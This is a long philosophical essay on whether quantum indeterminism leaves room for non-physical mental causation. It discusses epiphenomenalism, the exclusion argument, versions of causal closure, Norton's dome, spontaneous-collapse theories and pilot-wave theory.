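# Quantum Indeterminism and Mental Causation: Does Modern Physics Leave Room for the Mind?

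## The problem of mental causation and the quantum ideas it draws on

Mental causation is the influence of a person's mental life on the physical world, especially their own body. The philosophical survey *Recent Work on Mental Causation* gives the stock example of someone who holds a hand too close to a flame, feels pain and pulls the hand away. Asked why, the person would say that it hurt. But a physiologist can describe the same episode without mentioning pain. Receptors in the skin fire, signals travel to the spinal cord and brain, other signals travel back, and muscles contract. If that description has no gaps, it is unclear what the feeling contributed. Philosophers have argued about this since at least the seventeenth century, and some physicists have suspected since the early decades of quantum mechanics that their field bears on the answer.

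According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999), a person who touches a hot stove withdraws the hand before feeling the pain, so the pain cannot have caused the movement. This does not show that pain never causes action. In a slower case, a cook carrying a hot dish across a kitchen feels the heat build up and decides to put the dish down. Here the feeling comes before the action, and it is fair to ask whether the feeling helped cause it.

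The feeling itself, as opposed to the nerve signals, has phenomenal properties, which many writers call qualia. These are what an experience is like for whoever has it, such as the felt quality of pain or of red. Beliefs and desires are also mental, but arguments about them may not apply to feelings, or vice versa, and most of the difficulty here concerns feelings.

Physicalism is the view that everything, including experience, is physical or is nothing over and above the physical. Interactionism is the view that something non-physical and the body act on each other. Its best-known defender, René Descartes, proposed in 1649 that non-physical events could slightly change the shape of the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain. But on the physical account of motion, only a physical force changes the gland's shape.

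Epiphenomenalism is the view that physical processes produce experiences but that experiences cause nothing physical. It appeals to people who doubt that feelings are physical but hold that physical events already have sufficient physical causes, which would leave non-physical feelings with nothing physical to cause. The biologist T. H. Huxley, who defended the view in 1874, compared consciousness to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which accompanies the engine's work without influencing it. On this account, one event in the cook's brain causes both the pain and the setting down of the dish. The pain regularly comes before the action without causing it, just as a falling barometer comes before a storm.

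### James's argument from evolution

In *Are We Automata?* (1879), the American psychologist and philosopher William James compared feeling, as Huxley saw it, to a passenger whom the crew let stay aboard but forbid to touch the helm. He thought Huxley's view was false, and returned to it in a chapter of *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). There he wrote that taking the doctrine seriously means applying it to hard cases. If it were true, someone who knew Shakespeare's nervous system and surroundings completely could explain every mark and erasure in the manuscript of *Hamlet* without ever acknowledging that Shakespeare had thoughts.

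James's best-known argument starts from the fact that pleasures generally go with what benefits an animal and pains with what harms it. Suffocation, burns and hunger are disagreeable, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. Natural selection seems to explain this easily, since an animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and die within minutes. But the explanation works only if feelings affect what the animal does. If they have no effects, an animal that felt delight when burned would flee the fire as fast as one that felt agony, because the same nerves would move its legs. Neither animal would have a survival advantage, and the match between how things feel and what they do to the body would be a coincidence. James acknowledged exceptions such as drunkenness, but answered that they concern experiences that are not vital or not universal.

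One reply is that consciousness could be a by-product that spread because it accompanied a different trait that selection favoured. The philosopher Frank Jackson suggested this in 1982. Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, points out that James had tests for identifying by-products. James considered the morbid fear of heights to be one, because it varies enormously between people and does them more harm than good. By contrast, nearly everyone, in any culture, finds a broken limb worse than a pulled hair, and the whole range of pains from injury is varied, orderly and stable. Biologists ordinarily take that kind of complexity as a sign of selection.

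A better reply, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that selection works on the brain alone. Some neural events register what is happening to the body. Others belong to a reward system, which makes an animal repeat or avoid whatever set it off. Animals do well when the two systems work together, so selection can explain the match between them, and feelings simply follow from their neural causes. To finish the argument, though, the epiphenomenalist has to add that "pleasure" means whatever feeling is produced by the events that make an animal repeat something. That seems to settle the question by definition. If those events had produced what we now call agony, calling it "pleasure" would not have made it feel any better, and James wanted to explain why pleasure feels agreeable.

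A separate worry is that if the cook's pain does not cause the words "that hurts", the cook would apparently say them with or without the pain, and the report would be no evidence of a feeling. Epiphenomenalists answer that the same brain event causes both the pain and the words, so the cook would not have said the words without the pain. They think this is enough to make the report reliable.

In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent restates James's argument in modern terms. Kent argues that if consciousness has no effects, it is implausibly fine-tuned, because it looks like a finely developed aid to survival, full of attractions and aversions that appear to motivate us, yet makes no difference to the body. His earlier essay *Quanta and Qualia* (2016) gives the example of escaping a tiger. On the epiphenomenal view, we could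 escape just as nimbly while conscious of nothing, or only of some irrelevant physical fact about our kneecaps, so it is odd that we are in fact aware of the tiger.

Kent concludes that there may be undiscovered physical laws in which consciousness plays a part, and in 2026 gave the idea a credence of 0.2. The figure is low partly because nobody has seen dramatic anomalies in how living things behave, so any such effect would have to be subtle. In the 2016 essay, Kent also admits that equations for how feelings act on matter would seem to work equally well with the labels "painful" and "pleasurable" swapped. A law by which a certain feeling makes an animal back away does not require the feeling to be unpleasant. Kent had no answer to this problem then, and ten years later reported still struggling to sketch one. James's argument therefore makes it hard to believe that feelings have no effects,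 but it gives much weaker support to the view that they act on the brain from outside physics.

Physicalists have a simpler answer, which is that the pain is the brain process, or some feature of it, and so does whatever the process does, including contracting the muscles. Selection that acted on the process therefore acted on the pain. Robinson points out in *James's Evolutionary Argument* that James's reasoning favours physicalism as much as interactionism, since both let pleasures and pains have effects, and that both have difficulties of their own. The main difficulty for physicalism is whether identifying pain with a brain process is believable. Kent finds it perfectly consistent to imagine a universe that matches ours in every material detail but contains no experience, in which case experience is something additional to the material. Physicalists deny that such a universe is possible.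 Many of them also hold that mental properties depend on physical ones but are not identical with them, so they again face the question of what is left for mental properties to do.

### One electron, two directions

Anyone who thinks feelings are non-physical but still have physical effects needs a place in the brain where physical causes have not already settled what happens. James came close to describing one. He argued that a complicated brain is unstable, like a raindrop that lands on a mountain ridge and could run down either side, and that consciousness might help by making some outcomes more likely: "Consciousness produces nothing, it only alters the proportions." But he was writing decades before quantum mechanics, and by "accident" he meant causes too small to notice. Quantum mechanics appears to allow events with no hidden causes at all.

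Electrons have a property called spin, which makes each of them behave like a tiny magnet. An experimenter can measure spin along any direction, and the result is always one of two values. We can call these up and down for a vertical measurement, and left and right for a horizontal one. Suppose the experimenter measures vertically and the result is up. If a second vertical measurement follows straight afterwards, the result will always be up again. If the second measurement is horizontal instead, the result will be left in half of the trials and right in the other half.

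Physicists derive these figures from the electron's quantum state. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Issues in Quantum Theory*, a quantum state is a specification of probabilities for the possible results of every experiment one could perform on the system. After the first measurement the state is "up", and we can write it in terms of the horizontal direction:

|up⟩ = (1/√2) |left⟩ + (1/√2) |right⟩

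A sum of this kind is a superposition. The numbers in front are amplitudes, and the Born rule, which Max Born proposed in 1926, says that the probability of a result is the square of the size of its amplitude. Here (1/√2)² gives a probability of 1/2 for left and 1/2 for right. For a vertical measurement the amplitude of up is 1, so that result is certain. If the experimenter tilts the apparatus 60 degrees from the vertical, the amplitude for the result nearer to up is about 0.87 and its probability is 3/4. The state "up" therefore gives a certain result when measured vertically and even odds when measured horizontally. Myrvold (2022), in *Philosophical Issues raised by Quantum Theory and its Interpretations*, warns against dividing states into those that are superpositions and those that are not. Every state is a superposition of some others, and none gives certain results in both directions.

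Electrons in the state "up" always come out up in a vertical measurement. This rules out the simple version of the idea that half of them are really left and half are really right, and that we merely don't know which, because a shuffled batch of lefts and rights would come out up only half the time. The left part of the sum contributes an amplitude of 1/2 to the result up and 1/2 to the result down, while the right part contributes 1/2 to up and −1/2 to down. The total amplitude is therefore 1 for up and 0 for down. Physicists call this adding and cancelling interference.

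As long as nobody measures the electron, its state changes smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation,

iħ d/dt |ψ⟩ = H |ψ⟩

where |ψ⟩ is the state, ħ is a constant of nature and H stands for the system's total energy. In a suitable magnetic field, for example, the state turns steadily from "up" to "right", and it takes the same time on every run. The equation is deterministic: the state at one moment fixes the state at every other. It is also linear, which means that if a state is a sum of two parts, each part evolves as it would on its own and the result is the sum of the two results.

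Chance comes in with measurement. A horizontal measurement produces one definite occurrence, called an event, such as a click in the right-hand detector or a spot on the right-hand side of a photographic plate. From then on the experimenter uses the state "right" to predict what comes next, and this switch from "up" to "right" is called collapse. The next horizontal measurement will certainly give "right", but a vertical one, which would earlier have been certain to give "up", is now equally likely to give "up" or "down". Some physicists take collapse to be an update of the experimenter's knowledge, and others take it to be an abrupt physical change in the electron.

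Now let a stray particle pass the electron before anyone measures it, and suppose the particle ends up in one condition, A, if the electron is left and in another, B, if it is right. Because the evolution is linear, the pair ends up in the state

(1/√2) |left⟩|A⟩ + (1/√2) |right⟩|B⟩

This is entanglement. The pair has a state, but that state cannot be built from separate states for the electron and the particle. If the experimenter measures the electron vertically, the amplitudes from the two parts no longer add or cancel, because they belong to different conditions of the particle. Each part contributes a probability of 1/4 to up and 1/4 to down, so the result is 50/50, just as it would be for the shuffled batch. This loss of observable interference is called decoherence, and it happens extremely fast in warm, crowded matter, which is full of stray particles. The electron behaves as if its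 state had collapsed. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of Decoherence in Quantum Mechanics* explains that the relation between the two parts that makes interference possible has only spread over a larger system, and a suitable experiment on the electron and particle together could still reveal it.

The measurement problem comes from applying the same reasoning to the measuring device, which is also made of particles. A good device ends with its pointer at L if the electron is left and at R if it is right. If the electron starts in the state "up", linearity requires the final state to be a sum of "left, pointer at L" and "right, pointer at R". This sum is neither a state with the pointer at L nor one with the pointer at R, yet the experimenter sees a single result. Decoherence does not help, as Myrvold notes, because the device together with enough of its surroundings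 is still in a sum of two visibly different situations. Textbooks apply collapse at the moment of measurement, but do not specify precisely which physical processes count as measurements. The physicist John Bell concluded that the state given by the Schrödinger equation is either incomplete or wrong, and others avoid this choice by denying that only one result occurs. The philosopher of physics Emily Adlam, in *100 years of quantum mechanics*, argues that the problem is still unsolved a century after the theory began.

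### An opening, and something to use it

Arguments about quantum mechanics and the mind often confuse two questions. The first is whether physics leaves an opening, meaning that the electron's result, left or right, is still unsettled once we have put in all the physical facts and laws. The answer depends on how one solves the measurement problem. The second is whether a mind uses the opening. Even if there is an opening, the result might be pure chance, with nothing settling it. Most believers in quantum chance would presumably say this of a radioactive atom in a lump of rock, so a case for the mind needs some reason to think that brains differ from rocks in this respect.

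An account of mental causation through quantum events must also specify how the mind affects the odds. If a person's wish for "right" made an electron come up right six times in ten when the Born rule predicts five, the rule would be wrong for that electron. *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia* (Brownstein, 2025), a paper by an independent researcher, concludes that the Born rule must be changed. Brownstein argues that a theory with merely probabilistic outcomes is not closed and that qualia could guide which outcome occurs. The inference to a changed Born rule rests mainly on the claim that we could not otherwise write and talk about our experiences as we do. This is the earlier worry about speech, to which epiphenomenalists and physicalists each have a reply.

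A physicalist can also believe that physics is completely deterministic and still say that the cook put the dish down because it hurt, since on that view the pain is one of the physical causes. Only someone who thinks the pain is not physical needs indeterminism to leave room for it to affect what the cook does.

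## What causal closure says in classical and in quantum physics

Philosophers who doubt that a non-physical feeling could make anyone do anything usually rely on the exclusion argument. According to *The Exclusion Problem*, the argument goes back to Norman Malcolm in 1968, and the philosopher Jaegwon Kim later refined it. Gibb (2015), in *The Causal Closure Principle*, sets it out in three premises, which we can apply to the cook who puts down a hot dish because it hurts:

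1. Mental causation: some mental events have physical effects. The cook's pain helps cause the arm to lower the dish.
2. Closure: every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. Events in the cook's nerves and muscles were enough by themselves to lower the arm.
3. No systematic double causation: mental and physical causes do not regularly produce the same effects independently of each other.

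If all three are true, the pain must be one of the physical events.

The usual example of double causation is a victim struck at the same moment by two bullets, either of which would have been fatal. This can occasionally happen by chance, but if pain were a cause separate from the physical ones, every movement that anyone made because of pain would be doubly caused in this way. David Papineau, the best-known defender of closure, argues in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain* (2005) that some mechanism would have to ensure that a sufficient physical cause was in place whenever a mental cause acted, and that no plausible one is apparent. Someone who accepts closure, rejects double causation and still insists that pain is not physical has to give up mental causation and accept that pain causes no movement.

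Kim aimed a version of the argument at physicalists who think that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical to them. Suppose the cook's pain causes a decision to put the dish down. On this view the decision exists because the brain is in a certain state, so the pain can cause the decision only by causing that brain state. But the pain also depends on an earlier brain state, which seems to be enough to cause the later one. If closure is true, the argument concludes, the earlier brain state is the cause and the pain is not. Kim relied on the principle that an event cannot have two sufficient causes at the same time except in cases like the two bullets, and thought this was true almost by definition. *Recent Work on Mental Causation* reports critics' reply that the same reasoning seems to take causal power away from chemical and biological properties too, leaving it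 all at the lowest level of physics.

Physicalists who identify pains with brain events accept all three premises. Epiphenomenalists reject mental causation. So did Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who thought God had arranged mind and body in advance so that they would correspond without affecting each other. Most interactionists reject closure, although a few accept double causation instead. The physicalists Kim was attacking generally answer that the pain and the brain state are not independent in the way the two bullets are, because having the brain state guarantees having the pain.

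Another answer treats a cause as whatever makes the difference to an effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) gives the example of a pigeon that pecks at crimson tiles. If it would have pecked at any red tile, then the redness caused the pecking, and the exact shade was irrelevant. Similarly, the cook's pain might be the cause of the movement if any brain state that can underlie such a pain would have led to the movement. This argument does not require physics to leave any event undetermined.

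### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Determinism is the claim that the complete present state of the world and the laws of nature allow only one future. Closure is a claim about the causes of physical events. The claim that physics describes everything is a claim about what exists. Writers on the mind often conflate these claims, but we can imagine worlds in which one is true and another is false.

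Suppose a world contains nothing but radioactive atoms, and the laws give each atom some chance of decaying in the next hour. Physics describes everything in this world, and nothing non-physical acts on the atoms. But the world is not deterministic, since two atoms in the same state can have different futures.

Now suppose a world contains people whose non-physical pains act on matter according to a strict law, so that a pain of a given strength always exerts the same force on the same nerve cells. The complete state of this world, pains included, allows only one future, so determinism is true. Closure is false, because the physical events before a movement that a pain helps cause are not enough to produce it. If we change the law so that pains exert no force, closure becomes true and the world is still deterministic, but physics does not describe everything in it, since it leaves out the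 pains. Huxley thought our own world was like this second one.

The world with the pain force also shows that "physical" needs a definition. Physicists there could measure the force and write an equation for it. Montero argues in *Varieties of Causal Closure* that if "physical" means whatever physics can account for, physics could be complete in a world where minds are a basic ingredient and affect matter. Dualists would have no reason to object to closure in that sense. Montero therefore takes "physical" to mean "not mental at the most basic level". On this definition, closure could be false even if physics accounted for everything that happens. I will use this definition from here on.

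Kim sometimes treated closure and determinism as the same thing. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (*Causal Stance*, 2026) trace this to his idea that physical causation amounts to deterministic physical law. They prefer to separate the description of how physical states follow one another from talk of causes, and propose a way of speaking in which determinism is true and closure is false. But the physical states still follow one another exactly as before, so a feeling that counts as a cause in this way of speaking does not change where any particle goes, whereas an interactionist like Descartes wanted it to.

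### Newton's open list of forces

Papineau's history of the subject complicates the common view that classical physics left no room for the mind and that quantum mechanics reopened the question. Descartes thought that the world's total "amount of motion", or mass multiplied by speed, stays the same. Because speed has no direction, a mind could steer particles in the pineal gland without changing the total. Leibniz pointed out that this law was wrong. Collisions conserve momentum, which does have a direction, and in his physics they also conserve kinetic energy. He also held that bodies affect each other only by colliding. According to Papineau, these principles together imply closure, which is why Leibniz denied that minds act on bodies.

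Newton's physics, which replaced that of Leibniz, was more permissive. Newton's second law gives the acceleration of a body once we know the total force on it:

mass × acceleration = gravity + magnetic force + chemical force + …

The law sets no limit on the list of forces. Early Newtonians added forces as they needed them, including vital forces in living bodies and mental forces in creatures with minds. A mental force would make closure false without breaking any of Newton's laws. In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists accepted the conservation of energy. In Papineau's view, this meant that any mental forces had to follow strict laws, but it did not show that there were none.

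Closure therefore needs evidence of its own. Papineau finds it mainly in twentieth-century physiology. Researchers studied nerve cells and their chemistry in detail and found nothing that required forces beyond those that also act outside living bodies. If special mental forces existed, he argues, this research should have turned up some sign of them. By the 1950s most scientists had stopped believing in such forces, and philosophers began to publish arguments for physicalism based on closure.

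This argument relies on not having found something, so its strength depends on how hard people looked and how large the effect would be. Montero notes that the evidence clearly supports a weaker claim, that bodily movements always have bodily causes. The Roman poet Lucretius already argued this way. But an interactionist can agree that nerve signals help cause every movement and deny that they are the whole cause.

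Cucu claims in *Turning the Tables* that nobody has tried to find a complete physical explanation of voluntary action. When a person moves without an outside prompt, activity appears in roughly this order: the basal ganglia (cell clusters deep in the brain), the front of the brain, the areas that prepare movements, the motor cortex, the spinal cord and the muscles. Cucu asks what makes the first cells in this sequence fire faster. Nerve cells are always firing at a low rate, so a mind would only have to nudge an already active system, and physiologists could easily have missed this.

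That is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks the question is settled. But the cells at the start of Cucu's sequence receive signals from many other cells, and an experiment without an outside prompt does not remove that earlier activity. Nobody has traced all the causes of a cell's firing, but that is weak evidence that one of them is non-physical. Cucu argues separately that the known mechanisms could not start a voluntary action without breaking energy conservation.

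Dimitrijević (2019) objects that physiology counts only against mental forces of the Newtonian kind, which would show up as unexpected accelerations of matter. A mind might instead change the probabilities of the brain's states, so that many individually ordinary fluctuations happened together more often than expected by chance. Dimitrijević accepts that this would locally break the second law of thermodynamics, the statistical law that the disorder of an isolated system does not decrease. The proposal is consistent with physiologists' failure to find mental forces, but no observations support it. The probabilistic version of closure excludes it, because the mind would be changing the probabilities of physical events.

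### The mass on the dome

Newton's laws may not even guarantee determinism. Norton (2008), in *The Dome*, describes a small mass at rest on the very top of a frictionless dome. The dome has a special shape. At a distance r from the top, measured along the surface, it has dropped by a height

h = (2/3g) r^(3/2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The surface gets steeper in such a way that the outward force on a mass of one unit is exactly √r, so Newton's second law becomes

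d²r/dt² = √r

One solution is r = 0 at all times: the force at the top is zero, and the mass stays where it is. But there is another solution for any time T we care to choose. The mass stays at the top until T and then slides off, with

r = (t − T)⁴/144

For example, six units of time after T, r is 1296/144 = 9 and the acceleration, (t − T)²/12, is 3. This is the square root of r, as the law requires. At T, the force and the acceleration are both zero, so nothing pushes the mass off. Newton's laws allow it to leave at any time and in any direction, or never.

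Some critics say Newtonian physics contains an unwritten assumption of determinism. Norton replies that adding determinism as a fourth law would not tell us which of the motions happens. Others say the dome is unphysical. Norton agrees nobody could build one, partly because quantum mechanics forbids placing a mass exactly at the top and exactly at rest. A surface that gave way even slightly under the mass would also lose the required shape. But he is asking what Newton's theory implies, and its textbooks routinely use point masses and frictionless surfaces. Whether the dome counts as a proper Newtonian system depends on what we include in "Newtonian theory", and Norton admits that no experiment or proof can settle this.

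Nothing mental is involved in the example, since only gravity and the surface act on the mass. But unlike quantum mechanics, Newton's laws give no probabilities for the different departure times, so a mind that chose the moment would not need to exert a force or change any odds. In principle, then, Newton's laws leave more unsettled about the dome, an impossible object, than quantum mechanics does about an electron.

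### Which versions of closure survive chance

Gibb lists nine formulations of closure from the philosophical literature, and they are not equivalent. These are the main types, applied to an electron whose horizontal spin result, left or right, nothing determines in advance:

| Formulation | If the electron's result is undetermined |
|---|---|
| Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause | False, because nothing was sufficient for left rather than right |
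| Every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause | Can be true, but does not apply to the result |
| A physical event that has a cause at some time has a physical cause at that time | Can be true, but the physical cause may be only part of the story |
| Physical events have no non-physical causes | Can be true, but assumes what interactionists deny |
| Earlier physical events, together with the laws, determine every physical event or its chance | True if the physical state fixes the probability of left |

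Indeterminism contradicts only the version of causal closure in the top row. The next version avoids the problem by excluding undetermined events, but Montero observes that it then applies to very little if quantum events make up most or all of the world.

A version of closure can fail to support the exclusion argument even if nothing happens by chance. Lowe (2000), in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*, argues that every version is either too weak for the argument or stronger than the evidence supports. Suppose a brain event causes a non-physical mental event, which causes a movement. The brain event is a sufficient physical cause of the movement, so the version in the top row is true, even though the mental event has physical effects. The movement does not have two independent causes, because the brain event causes it through the mental event.

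A physicalist could reply that there must be a sufficient physical cause at every moment before the movement. Lowe thinks this goes beyond the evidence, because finding a sufficient cause in the brain 100 milliseconds before a movement does not show that there is another at 90 milliseconds, when the mental event might be contributing. But the laws of physics connect the states of a system at every moment, so anyone who thinks these laws hold in the brain without additions will expect a sufficient cause at 90 milliseconds too. The disagreement is therefore about whether the laws need additions in the brain, which is the question physiology was meant to answer.

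Lowe also suggests that mental events might explain why separate chains of events in the brain come together to produce a movement. If the wind blows a slate off a roof just as a man walks underneath, his death is a coincidence, but not if a jealous neighbour set a tripwire to bring the slate down. An intention might similarly be the reason nerve signals converge in what looks like a coincidence. On this account the physical chains have no gaps, and a physiologist could not detect the mind's contribution. Papineau's evidence therefore does not count against the view, but no physiological evidence could support it either.

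Gibb's own objection is to the idea of a sufficient cause. Suppose a barrier protects a vase from a flying rock, but someone presses a button that blows up the barrier, and the rock breaks the vase. On the theory of causation that Gibb considers, causes are things exercising their powers, so the rock and the fragile vase cause the breakage. Pressing the button only stops the barrier from preventing it. The causes were therefore not sufficient for the breakage, since the same rock and vase would not have produced it with the barrier in place. Gibb thinks that mental events could have the same role as pressing the button. They would matter to what the body does without causing its movements.

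Physicalists can respond that all the physical facts together, including the absence of barriers, fix what happens. The button is a physical object, so this is true of the vase. If a non-physical decision played the button's part, two brains in the same physical state could do different things, depending on whether the decision was there. Papineau's opponents might say that the decision was not strictly a cause, but the physical facts would still not have determined the outcome.

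### Probabilistic closure

The version of closure in the bottom row of the table was designed with quantum mechanics in mind. Papineau (1993), in *Philosophical Naturalism*, states it as the claim that earlier physical events, according to physical laws, either determine every physical event or determine its chances. We can write this more exactly. Let E be a physical event, let P be the complete physical state at some earlier time, and let L be the physical laws. Then

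chance of E, given P and L = chance of E, given P, L and N

where N is any non-physical fact that already holds at that earlier time. Once we know the whole physical state, knowing about a person's feelings as well would not improve our prediction, even if the prediction is only a probability.

Physicalists think probabilistic closure is enough for the exclusion argument. Suppose the state of the cook's brain gives a 0.7 chance that the cook will put the dish down within a second. If a non-physical pain had any influence, the chance would presumably have been different without it, say 0.4, with the brain in the same state. But then the brain state did not fix the chance at 0.7, and probabilistic closure is false. So if probabilistic closure is true, a cause that changes the chances of physical events must be physical. The exclusion argument works as before, with "enough to fix the chance"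 in place of "sufficient".

The argument assumes that a cause must change the chance of its effect, an assumption that Papineau's encyclopedia entry qualifies with "presumably". The physicists Rodolfo Gambini and Jorge Pullin, in *Quantum panprotopsychism and the structure and subject-summing combination problem* (2024), think this step is circular. They accept that quantum theory fixes the probabilities, but they hold that a non-physical cause could lie behind a series of individual results, and that physicalists exclude this only by assuming from the start that the results are random. They are right that we cannot learn from the probabilities alone whether anything settles the single case. Still, a physicalist can accept that point and ask what difference the hidden cause would make to the cook, if the cook would put the dish down just as often without it. An interactionist then has to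 explain how a mind could choose results without changing their probabilities.

A more direct challenge is to deny that the physical state fixes the probabilities. Quantum theory gives probabilities for left and right only after someone has decided to measure horizontally. The physicist Henry Stapp argues that nothing in the physical state of the universe determines this decision, and concludes in *Physicalism versus quantum mechanics* (2008) that modern physics has abandoned closure. But a theory may leave out the experimenter's decision without implying that the decision has no physical causes. Physicists usually treat the choice of measurement as an input, just as an engineer treats the load on a bridge as an input even though it has a cause.

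The evidence for probabilistic closure is much better for electrons than for people. Physicists have confirmed the Born rule in a great many experiments, but nothing comparable exists for the molecules in the brain of someone making a decision. For the brain, the thesis rests on Papineau's argument from physiology and the assumption that molecules behave there as they do elsewhere. That makes it a reasonable bet, and the cases of Cucu and Dimitrijević barely change how likely it is. But it is an empirical conclusion that quantum theory does not prove.

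### Does indeterminism defeat Kim's argument?

The neuroscientist Peter Ulric Tse argues in *Ontological Indeterminism undermines Kim's Exclusion Argument* (2013) that Kim's argument fails if the world is indeterministic. Kim's principle is that if an event has a sufficient cause, no separate event occurring at the same time as that cause can also cause it. If an electron's state allows it to go either left or right, that state is not a sufficient cause of its going left, so Kim's principle does not apply and another cause could contribute.

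Tse anticipates that Kim's defenders will replace the premise, perhaps with the claim that earlier physical states are sufficient for the whole set of possible results and their probabilities. Tse replies that a mental event depends on what actually happens in the brain, not on a set of possibilities. The new argument's conclusion therefore does not follow, he argues, because one premise is about possible events and the other is about actual ones. He compares this to reasoning from "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a robot".

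The philosopher Neil Levy replied that Tse had misunderstood closure, which in Levy's view means only that physical causes account for physical events, whether or not physics is deterministic. Tse answered that Papineau and Kim themselves defined closure in terms of sufficient causes, and that "account for" is ambiguous. Quantum physics accounts for the probability that an electron comes out left, but on standard versions of the theory it does not explain why this electron came out left.

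Tse is right about the version of the argument he attacks. The formulation in the top row of the table is false if any physical effect is undetermined, and Kim's principle requires a sufficient cause. But probabilistic closure does not mix possible events with actual ones in the way he describes. The electron is actually in the state "up", and this state gives the result that actually occurs a chance of 1/2. Likewise, the cook's brain is actually in a certain state, which gives a certain chance to the movement that follows. If the pain changes that chance and is not part of the physical state, then the physical state did not fix the chance. The argument therefore works without a sufficient cause, if a cause must make a difference to the chance of its effect.

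Tse's own proposal is consistent with probabilistic closure. He is a physicalist, and suggests that the physical basis of a present mental event might bias which possibilities become actual in the near future. For example, a brain might set a criterion that many different patterns of input could meet, and which of them meets it might be a matter of chance. The bias would then come from the physical state of the brain. But indeterminism does not help answer Kim's question of whether the mental event does anything beyond what its physical basis does. Tse could reply that the criterion matters and the exact arrangement of particles does not, but this is the same answer as in the example of the pigeon and the red tiles, and it would work equally well in a deterministic world.

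## Which readings of quantum mechanics leave outcomes open

The equations of quantum mechanics do not establish whether physics leaves any outcomes open for a mind to determine. The Schrödinger equation is deterministic, and the probabilities in the Born rule could reflect either chance or ignorance. A tossed coin, for example, lands heads half the time even if its initial speed and spin determine how it lands.

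In the earlier example, an experimenter measures the horizontal spin of an electron in the state "up". An uneven magnetic field bends the left part of the state one way and the right part the other, and a spot appears on the left of a screen. The main interpretations differ on why it appears there.

### Textbook collapse

On the textbook account, there is no reason why an electron's state collapsed to "left", and it could equally well have collapsed to "right". McKeever and Nazir (2026), in *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, write that supporters of the Copenhagen interpretation, a loose family of views, agree that the quantum state is the most complete description possible of a single electron and that results are objectively random.

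If quantum outcomes are open, a non-physical cause could select the outcome of a single event, such as "left", or it could change the odds, which would violate the Born rule. In *Are There Quantum Effects Coming from Outside Space-time?*, the physicist Gisin (2010) suggests that free will might influence the probabilities of quantum events, though he admits that the idea is vague and not very original.

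But textbooks do not specify what counts as a measurement, so it is unclear whether any of these openings occur in the cook's brain. Some versions of the Copenhagen view do not support openness. In one of them, QBism, a quantum state is a person's set of beliefs about their own future experiences, and being unsure of a result does not imply that nature has left it open.

Morita (2022), in *Why the future cannot be open in the quantum world*, argues that the textbook view is unstable. If the quantum state describes the physical facts completely, and measurement is a physical process like any other, then the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic, should cover measurement too. An open result would therefore require something non-physical to intervene. Morita finds this unacceptable and concludes that the future is not open. An interactionist could accept the reasoning and welcome the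 intervention, as those who think consciousness causes collapse do. But the argument assumes that every physical process obeys the Schrödinger equation exactly, which some physicists deny.

### Spontaneous collapse

In 1986 GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed changing the equation. In their theory, known as GRW, every particle has a tiny chance of localising, meaning that its spread-out state suddenly shrinks to a small region. McKeever and Nazir put the rate at about 10⁻¹⁶ per second. A lone electron would go more than 300 million years on average before localising, so experiments on single electrons look just as they would without localisation. A pointer made of 10²³ particles, however, undergoes about ten million localisations a second. When the electron becomes entangled with the pointer, the first localisation puts the whole pointer at L or at R, with the odds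 that the Born rule gives.

So chance determines whether the outcome is left or right, but the theory now specifies when and how this happens, without mentioning observers or measurements. The openings occur in rocks as well as in brains. A non-physical cause could still determine where a localisation happens. It could do little with a single ion in a nerve cell, though, because it takes about 10¹⁶ particles to produce one localisation a second. The alternatives would usually have to spread to a great deal of matter before there was a localisation to influence.

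Unlike the other readings considered here, this one makes predictions of its own. Random collapses would shake charged particles and make them give off faint X-rays. *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (2025) reports a search for these X-rays using a dark-matter detector filled with liquid xenon. The results require the collapse rate divided by the square of the localisation distance to be below 3.0 × 10⁻³ per second per square metre. The usual GRW values, 10⁻¹⁶ per second and 10⁻⁷ metres, give 10⁻², more than three times the limit. The limit applies to a later version of the theory in which collapse is continuous, and it assumes that the random disturbance is equally strong at all frequencies, so other versions are not ruled out. Detecting such radiation would be the closest thing yet to experimental evidence that outcomes are open.

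### Particles that always have positions

Louis de Broglie presented a different theory in 1927, and David Bohm rediscovered it in 1952. In the de Broglie–Bohm theory, or pilot-wave theory, the electron always has a definite position. Its quantum state, written as a wave spread over space, never collapses. It guides the electron, whose velocity is

dx/dt = (1/m) ∇S

where m is the mass and ∇S is the rate at which the wave's phase S changes from place to place. Given the wave and the starting position, there is only one path the electron can take.

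*On the objectivity of measurement outcomes* (2021) states that in a vertical measurement, a particle in the upper half of the incoming wave packet goes up and one in the lower half goes down. In our horizontal measurement, the spot appeared on the left because the electron started in the left half.

The theory does not bring back the idea that half the electrons were "left" all along. Oldofredi (2026), in *Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, explains that reversing the magnet changes the result for an electron with the same starting position. The electron still goes to the left side of the screen, but that side now counts as "right". *The Pilot-Wave Perspective on Spin* (2013) concludes that such spin components are not properties of the particle. The electron has a position, and the result comes from that position together with the apparatus.

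If the electrons' positions follow the Born rule at the start, the equation of motion ensures that they continue to, so half of a long run of electrons go left. Allori and Bricmont (2025) explain in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* that a measuring instrument cannot locate an electron more precisely than this distribution allows, because the instrument's own particles follow it too. So we cannot predict which way an electron will go, even though the outcome is not open.

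Deterministic pilot-wave theory leaves no outcome for a non-physical cause to settle, so such a cause would have to push the particles off their paths or alter the wave. Brownstein proposes that when the wave of a brain splits into branches, qualia switch the particles from one branch to another. This breaks the equation of motion, much as a mental force would have added to the forces in Newtonian physics. Brownstein also notes that another version of the theory, in which the particles move partly at random, makes the same predictions. So even someone who believes that particles have definite positions has to choose between determinism and chance.

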